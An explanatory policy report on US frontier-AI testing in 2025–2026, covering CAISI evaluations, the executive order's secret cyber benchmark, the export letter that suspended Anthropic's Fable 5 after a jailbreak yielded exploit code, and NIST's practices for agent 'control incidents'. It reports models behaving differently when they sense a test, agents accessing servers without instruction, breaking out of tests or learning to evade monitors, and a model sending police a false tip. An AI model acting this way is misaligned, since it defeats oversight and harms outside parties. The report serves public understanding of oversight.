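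Evaluators doubt that test results carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that results may not be very informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem grows as testers move from single models to systems of several agents.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Mallen still thinks testing has produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks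 in pursuit of very long-term goals, so the results are still useful if read narrowly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators because the companies hold all the bargaining power. A government should be harder to dictate to than a small non-profit, but CAISI also needs access to the companies' models and cannot compel the companies to provide it.

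### Testing after the January 2025 revocation

Federal testing grew after Trump revoked Biden's order, while the public learned less about its results. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in place. In February 2025, weeks after the revocation, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced a partnership to develop new voluntary tests, whose results developers could share with the government. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of 2025 describe deeper work than the tests of 2024. By May 2026 five developers had agreements, up from two, and a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the two original partnerships were continuing.

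It is unclear how much the number of tests grew, because NIST has not said how many of its 40 or more evaluations came before the revocation.

The testing centre has become less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. He was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The centre gets $10 million a year, about 7% of the estimated $144 million cost of one training run at Biden's threshold.

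In May 2026, while officials were still preparing Trump's new order, the Commerce Department followed White House instructions to take down the announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, after Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributed both instructions to people familiar with the matter, who said testing inside the government continued. The evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came out afterwards, so officials must have allowed at least one exception.

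In November, the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could soften or bury findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the President could bring the centre influence and money. The same month, the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that had followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

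The fact that testing continued shows that it did not depend on Biden's reporting duty, at least once the testing centre existed. Companies had their own reasons to take part. CAISI offered them skilled attackers and national-security expertise, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies may also have wanted to avoid stricter requirements. The agreements of May 2026 became public a day after reports that the administration was considering requiring government review before release. The companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than that, but they would have known that officials were becoming less relaxed about AI.

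Biden's order may still have been needed to get testing started. NIST set up the institute after the order, and in 2024 it said that the tests would build on the order and on the companies' voluntary commitments. If there had been no federal team of testers, the Trump administration would have had to recruit one before signing any agreements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and criticised regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". He kept it testing models for much the same dangers.

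## How federal reviews and export controls changed model releases in 2026

Until 2026, federal testing left developers free to decide when to release a model. In June 2026, the Trump administration began to influence when companies released their models and who could use them. It issued an executive order asking for early access to models, and ten days later it sent an export-control letter that led Anthropic to take two models offline.

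### The cyber benchmark and the 30-day review

Executive Order 14409 relies on tests of a model's capabilities rather than the amount of compute used to train it. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and other officials.

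A capability test can catch a model like Osier's, which wrote better attack code than Larkfield's but used too little compute to cross Biden's threshold. However, developers cannot tell for themselves whether a model will count, because the tests and their threshold are secret. The order lets them ask the government while the model is still in development.

A developer with a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Early access for partners is meant to let hospitals, banks and utilities find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get an equally good tool. If Larkfield handed over its model on 1 September and officials used the full 30 days, its partners would get the model on 1 October. The public would get it later, on no fixed date, because the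 order sets no length for the partner stage.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot claim a licensing power under section 3, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The unpublished framework

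The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It reviewed the text with companies on 4 August but did not publish it, although the order makes only the benchmark secret. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Axios, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini, 2026).

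The framework still does not seem to be public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it. In November, the administration declined to release key documents about it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the White House meetings. The framework covers closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, it limits which employees can use the model and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. Testing a nearly finished model is more informative about the eventual product, but it leaves the developer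 less time to fix problems.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Review before release would be most valuable for these models because a company cannot recall downloaded copies after someone finds a problem, whereas it can switch off a closed model. Officials have not publicly explained the exclusion. They may have decided that no American company had an open model capable enough to worry about, or they may have wanted to protect open development.

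The Federation of American Scientists objected in October that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. She also proposed that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since a hospital or a utility currently cannot tell whether it qualifies. The tests themselves could stay secret under both proposals.

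### Three weeks in June

Anthropic was already restricting access to its most capable models when Trump signed the order. In April it had shared Mythos Preview with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding security flaws to distribute more widely, according to Fortune (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives these dates and most of the company's account of what followed.

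Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

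Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A law firm's article on Mondaq says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

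The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The letter's restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws found with it were minor, already known and discoverable by other public models. It later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check either side's claims.

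On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had over 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters figure in The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed offline.

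Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

### The legal basis and the objections to it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about selling chips to China. The letters take effect immediately, without public comment.

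Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identified two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

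They doubted that either ground justified the letter's full scope. The regulations control "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 was required for. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights, but not access to a model as a service.

A customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the weights. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export, and companies relied on those opinions. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

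The letter's worldwide scope is hardest to defend, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the letter required a licence for a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian officer. The lawyers did accept that a model with strong hacking abilities might well interest foreign intelligence services.

Four members of the House, from both parties, raised some of these objections with Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing the order. Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their own bills on frontier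 AI in July.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. No court seems to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Anthropic did not sue. The letter worked regardless of its legality because a company loses customers every day its main product is offline, and even a quick lawsuit could have taken longer than the 18 days it took to negotiate an end to the controls.

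### Who caused each restriction

The table lists the major restricted releases between April and September 2026 and the party on record as causing each restriction. The dates for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), and the date for Gemini 4 Argon comes from 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026).

| Model | Announced | Limited access | General release | On record as the cause |
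|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | From April, selected companies and institutions | None; Anthropic released Fable 5 as the public version | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners from 9 June; nobody from 12 June; approved US organisations from 26 June | None | Anthropic for the limit to partners; Commerce for the suspension and the approved list |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | None | 9 June; withdrawn 12 June; back on 1 July | Commerce |
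| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | From 26 June, a small group of partners | 9 July | The government, by request |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | From 3 September, selected organisations | Planned for the following days | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Restricted at first | Unclear | Unclear |

The government is on record as having caused three delays, of 19 days for Fable 5, 14 days for the organisations that regained Mythos 5 first, and 13 days for GPT-5.6. Only OpenAI's case involved a request. Mayer Brown quoted an unnamed developer as saying that it had previewed the models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI did this on 26 June.

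Anthropic's own restriction lasted longer than any of these. The company kept Mythos Preview from the public throughout and publicly released no model of that class until June. OpenAI likewise limited Astra's advanced cyber functions under its own safety rules. Officials may also have reviewed Astra, since the federal framework was complete by then, but the framework is secret, so this is hard to know. Google's reason for restricting Argon has not been established, so the restriction can't yet be attributed to either company policy or government action.

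Anthropic gave defenders a model first in April, two months before Trump signed the order, and says it worked closely with officials for about ten weeks as they developed their approach. The trusted-partner stage may therefore have been partly copied from Anthropic. The government added its own say over the partners and the timing, and at least once, for GPT-5.6, a staged release that OpenAI would probably not have chosen. According to Axios, OpenAI called government reviews of its model unsustainable, which suggests that it would have released the model sooner without them.

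### Whether a request is voluntary

A company can legally decline the 30-day review, but it knows that Commerce can take its model off the market within hours and has done so. The Next Web argued that secret benchmarks, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview amount in practice to a gate that companies cannot evaluate or challenge. Lutnick's description of the June talks supports this reading, since it uses the language of licensing. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes his post, in which he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

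The pressure from the threat depends on how a company weighs a late launch against a shutdown. Suppose Larkfield expects that agreeing to a request will delay its launch by 13 days, as happened with GPT-5.6. It expects that refusing would bring a one-in-ten chance of an export order and a 19-day shutdown, or 1.9 lost days on average. Larkfield would still agree if it thought a day of shutdown was at least seven times as bad as a day of delay. Many companies would judge a shutdown that harshly, because it breaks products customers already depend on and puts managers at risk of prosecution.

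Anthropic had not refused anything, and it had let the government and others test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. Commerce still acted three days after the release because of something Amazon's researchers found. Taking part in a review did not protect Anthropic, which somewhat weakens the reason to take part. The administration said Anthropic's mistake was not responding seriously to a complaint, so a rival would learn to take such complaints seriously whether or not it had agreed to a review.

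The threat is also weaker if a court would overturn the next letter. No other American developer is publicly known to have received one for an AI model. House members asked whether Commerce intended to send more, and there seems to have been no public answer. Still, a developer would be taking a serious risk by assuming that Commerce would not send another, since Lutnick never conceded that he lacked the power to do so.

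### Safety gains and costs to users

The clearest technical result of the June episode is a new classifier that screens requests to Fable 5. Anthropic trained it while working with the government and says it blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

The classifier probably did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic's system passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code as Fable 5. A blocked user may therefore get much the same answer. Anthropic also says that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconveniences legitimate users.

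Anthropic's other promises could matter more. It promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. A shared scale might have led Commerce to respond more mildly in June, or shown why a severe response was justified.

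The main argument for giving trusted partners early access is that they can repair flaws before attackers find them. The law firm's article on Mondaq gives some reason to believe this, since it mentions reports that Mythos found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. But there seems to be no public count of the vulnerabilities that partners patched during any of the limited releases, and without one nobody can say how much the weeks of delay improved safety. The clearinghouse that the June order set up to coordinate the repair of software flaws would be in a good position to publish one.

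The export order may have temporarily reduced safety. From 12 to 26 June, the Glasswing partners could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own systems. Attackers lost much less, because the public model's safeguards already blocked them from using most of its hacking ability, and other models could do what the Amazon researchers had shown.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. According to The State of AI, companies in finance, healthcare and infrastructure lost the models overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode to other G7 leaders as a warning about relying on American technology. Foreign businesses now have to consider that a tool they build on may become unavailable just as suddenly. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so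 that it can comply with a similar order without cutting off all users.

### The American AI Security Act

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make review compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing them or deploying substantially modified versions. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range of dangers than the cyber benchmark covers.

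The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, and could extend that by another 30. If Larkfield submitted a model on 1 March, the review would end by 31 March, or by 30 April with the extension. Larkfield would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but it could release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the weakness of any voluntary scheme is that a major developer can decline to take part. That has not been the main problem so far, because the leading American developers have all agreed to some federal testing, but it could become one if a company thought a rival was about to overtake it.

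The June episode is a better argument for a statute. Anthropic, the company with the most reason to resent government intervention, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The export letter had no published criteria, and Lutnick could keep it in force for as long as he liked. Gottheimer's bill would at least set a deadline and apply one procedure to every covered developer. It would also have Commerce write the rules and the NSA apply them, which would partly address the Federation of American Scientists' objection.

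The most obvious drawback is delay. OpenAI began releasing Astra 56 days after it released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, so a full 60-day review would have lasted longer than the interval between the two releases. Developers could submit a model before finishing it, but the NSA would then not be testing the final product. The rule on modified versions could also delay fixes. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. If a developer had to wait weeks for approval of a substantial fix, its users would remain exposed. Commerce could avoid this by exempting urgent security fixes in its rules.

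The deadline protects developers from an indefinite hold, but they could release models before an overworked NSA finishes testing them. Five of the six releases in the table came within four months, and the bill would also cover smaller updates. A review of 30 calendar days gives the NSA about 21 working days if it starts on the first day, just above the 20 that several independent evaluators consider necessary.

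Like BIS's proposed reports, the information collected under a compulsory framework would attract spies and hackers. The Congressional Research Service sees this risk in the voluntary framework too, but a compulsory one would gather the details of every covered model in one place.

A review before release might not have prevented what happened in June. Federal testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch, but the technique that alarmed officials became known only afterwards. A new review by itself also would not remove Commerce's export powers. Unless Congress limited those too, the Secretary could send a developer another letter even after the NSA had cleared its model.

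## How voluntary federal guidance reached developers' safety rules

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. NIST is part of the same department but can only give advice. Developers may follow that advice because they agree with it, or because their customers, auditors and insurers expect them to. But NIST also learns from the leading developers, so its guidance may simply match what they already do.

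### What NIST asks developers to do

Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks (House Science Committee, 2026), and NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is for any organisation that builds or uses AI, including hospitals buying diagnostic software and developers such as OpenAI. Its four parts advise organisations to decide who is responsible for risk ("govern"), work out what a system is for and whom it could harm ("map"), test it ("measure") and act on the results ("manage").

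NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, but it advises developers to safely stop work on a system that poses unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks.

In July 2024 NIST added a *profile* that applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile covers twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, privacy breaches and help with making weapons, and suggests about 200 actions for managing them.

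On the same day, the US AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on dual-use foundation models (NIST AI 800-1), which is much closer to the concerns of frontier developers. Under it, developers should predict how people might misuse a planned model, decide what level of risk they will not accept, protect the weights from theft, test for dangerous abilities, and release the model only once they have the risk under control. NIST revised the draft in January 2025, five days before Trump revoked Biden's order, and does not seem to have issued a final version. The draft was the closest NIST came to completing the red-teaming guidance that Biden's reporting duty was supposed to rely on.

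On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents that occur during the training or testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break limits its operator set. The AI system itself causes a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system.

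Suppose one of Larkfield's agents, during training on long programming tasks, finds a badly configured gateway and uses it to log into a customer's server. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to do it. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find such gaps frequently, so Larkfield should already have placed *canaries* (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them) outside the permitted area. Larkfield's software should then shut down the agent and pause similar ones. Staff should preserve the weights and logs, and have humans and a model from a different family check the facts of the incident.

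Before restarting, Larkfield should rebuild the environment from verified copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should tell the customer and meet any legal reporting duties. It can then voluntarily send its account of the incident to CAISI and the NSA.

The agencies also warn that the response can affect what a model learns. If Larkfield penalised the agent only when a monitor caught it, the agent might learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which means fixing the problem without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.

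These details come mostly from an article by the lawyer Frances Green in the National Law Review. She points out that the agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from *prompt injection*, hidden text that hijacks an agent. If text on a malicious web page had caused Larkfield's agent to log into the server, the break-in would not count as a control incident, even though the harm to the customer would be the same.

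TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the practices are mainly for companies that train or test agents. Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time. The author sells security services to potential victims, but the objection is reasonable because the agencies tell developers to notify outsiders whose systems an agent has compromised, yet offer those outsiders little advice.

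Notification is also one of the few practices whose adoption outsiders could measure. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an OpenAI agent breached a government system, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Both incidents happened before the agencies published the practices. If developers detect incidents and warn victims much faster in 2027, the guidance may be part of the reason, but so may the bad publicity.

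### Routes from advice to practice

The federal government can make following its guidance a condition of selling to it. In a March 2024 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies spend money, told agencies to test AI before using it where it could affect people's safety or rights. It also encouraged them to require red-teaming results and compliance with relevant NIST standards when buying generative AI, particularly dual-use foundation models. A second memorandum that September gave more detailed advice on purchasing.

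OMB only encouraged those terms, so a developer would have faced them only if officials had written them into its contract. OMB replaced both memoranda in April 2025. The new ones still call for testing before agencies use AI for "high-impact" purposes, but they put more emphasis on buying American products and avoiding dependence on one supplier. Both pairs of memoranda exempt national security systems. They mainly govern what agencies do with AI, and a developer can satisfy them with documents and product settings, without changing how it trains its next model.

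The government's bargaining power is hard to judge. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their products for $1. Companies this eager for federal business might accept a testing clause, but the sales themselves gave them little reason to rewrite a safety framework.

Federal purchasing can also work against a developer's safety rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi counts Anthropic's clash with the Department of War over limits on military use of its models among the decisions that badly hurt the company. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. That would make something close to the October reporting advice compulsory for them.

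Guidance can also matter in court. If the customer sued Larkfield for negligence, the court would ask whether Larkfield had taken reasonable care, and the customer's lawyers could show that it had ignored published federal advice. Green expects the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care, and their definitions to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. Some states go further. Texas, for example, offers a legal defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile and find a violation themselves. No lawsuit seems to have tested the October practices yet.

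Auditors might be the most promising route because they need criteria to audit against. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service from the American accountants' professional body and the certification company AIUC that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. An auditor could use the October practices similarly by asking Larkfield to show that it had replayed the incident and that the new controls caught it.

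### Which came first

In September 2023 Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which ties stronger safeguards to specified dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework* in December. The dates of their main elements can be set against those of the federal guidance:

| Element | Federal guidance | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds set in advance | Draft AI 800-1, July 2024 | September 2023 | December 2023 |
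| Protecting model weights | Draft AI 800-1, July 2024 | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Stopping development if risks are too high | Risk Management Framework, January 2023, in general terms | Pledge in September 2023, removed February 2026 | December 2023, qualified April 2025 |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Generative AI profile, July 2024 | No threshold | Tracked from December 2023, dropped April 2025 |
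| Bias and privacy | Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Outside the policy | Outside the framework |

NIST's draft came ten months after Anthropic's policy and shares its main ideas, so on thresholds and weight security, developers mostly influenced the government. NIST's advice to stop came before Anthropic's pledge, but NIST did not say which capabilities should trigger a halt, and Anthropic's version was much more specific. METR, the non-profit evaluator, had promoted the idea of such policies under its former name, ARC Evals.

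The two companies' frameworks mostly leave out topics that NIST addressed first. They cover only severe harms, so other company policies handle bias and privacy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion nine months after NIST listed threats to information integrity among its twelve risks, and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and other measures. NIST never asked companies to cover every risk in the same document, so these omissions contradict its profile less than they appear to.

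Developers have also asked NIST to adopt their approach. In March 2025 Google suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST lead on "guidelines for responsible scaling and security protocols", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. "Responsible scaling" was Anthropic's name for its policy.

The October practices also drew on both government and industry. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) traces NIST's work on incidents to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on incident-response standards. More than 400 people from government, industry and elsewhere joined a NIST workshop in May, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A NIST slide deck, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), includes a section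 on how the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, shares information. ExecutiveGov reports that members of NIST's AI consortium commented on the practices.

Guidance copied from the best developers could still improve the others, but the timing suggests that a pledge by the companies themselves did so first. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, while NIST's draft guidance on misuse was still open for comment.

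NIST's influence on Anthropic's policy is clearest in ordinary computer security. The October 2024 version lists outside guidance that the company should follow where appropriate when protecting model weights. The list includes NIST's secure software development framework and its catalogue of security controls, but not the AI Risk Management Framework. Federal contractors and auditors have long used both security documents. Anthropic might well have followed them even if its policy had never mentioned them, because large customers ask about such standards.

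### Saying that a company uses the framework

In July 2023 Microsoft promised to implement the AI Risk Management Framework broadly, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 follows the framework's four functions. But Microsoft had published an internal standard in June 2022, seven months before NIST finished the framework, that required impact assessments. The framework may have filled gaps in Microsoft's process, or it may have mostly supplied new headings for work the company already did.

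Microsoft would answer yes to the survey question "Does your organisation use the NIST framework?" whether or not the framework had changed its practices. It would be more informative to ask the company to name a test, safeguard or release decision it changed after reading the framework, and to describe what it did before.

No public survey seems to have asked frontier developers how they use voluntary federal guidance. A general business survey would mostly reach companies that buy AI, and they might count circulating a checklist as using the guidance. Because there are only about half a dozen leading American developers, comparing dated versions of their safety rules is more informative than a survey percentage would be.

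### Rules that changed without any change in the law

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework at any time. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, in the third version of its policy. It had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

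Both companies reasoned that a developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers, while a rival may build the dangerous model anyway. This is a serious argument against unilateral pledges, but it applies in exactly the situations the pledges were meant for. A promise to stop only when comfortably ahead applies only when stopping would do the company little harm.

Anthropic's change also departed from federal guidance that was still in place. In 2023, NIST advised halting systems whose risks could not be managed, with no exception for companies with close rivals. The Seoul agreement has no such exception either. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. NIST had no power to block the change, and no body enforces the Seoul agreement.

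Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, complains that alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Internal use matters because a company can run a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company redacts and reviews these reports. Publishing such changes lets outsiders follow them.

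Then, in November, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, though it had not promised to do so. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

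Several of these steps resemble the October practices, which advise developers to restrict access to weights and to start a training run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because agents from several companies, including Anthropic, had broken out of tests that summer, which would have been reason enough to tighten security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

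In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He wants Congress to require risk assessments before training and to let regulators block models, including ones used only inside a company. His company's record supports him. The company dropped a promise to pause and then chose to delay within nine months, and nobody outside it could have forced or prevented either decision.

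Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's other promises, but the company usually judges for itself whether it has kept them. One goal was to build a method of finding jailbreaks that matched everyone in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is more than most companies disclose, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed. Its risk assessments receive some outside review. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

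### The White House accord

The one-page accord of September 2026 covers similar ground. Its signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Each signatory agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promised to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of the board oversees both. The 2023 commitments already included outside testing of models. The main additions are audits of the company's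 controls and a role for the board.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that many developers already had internal safety teams, so the accord may have changed little in that respect at Anthropic or OpenAI. It is unclear how many signatories already had an outside auditor for their controls.

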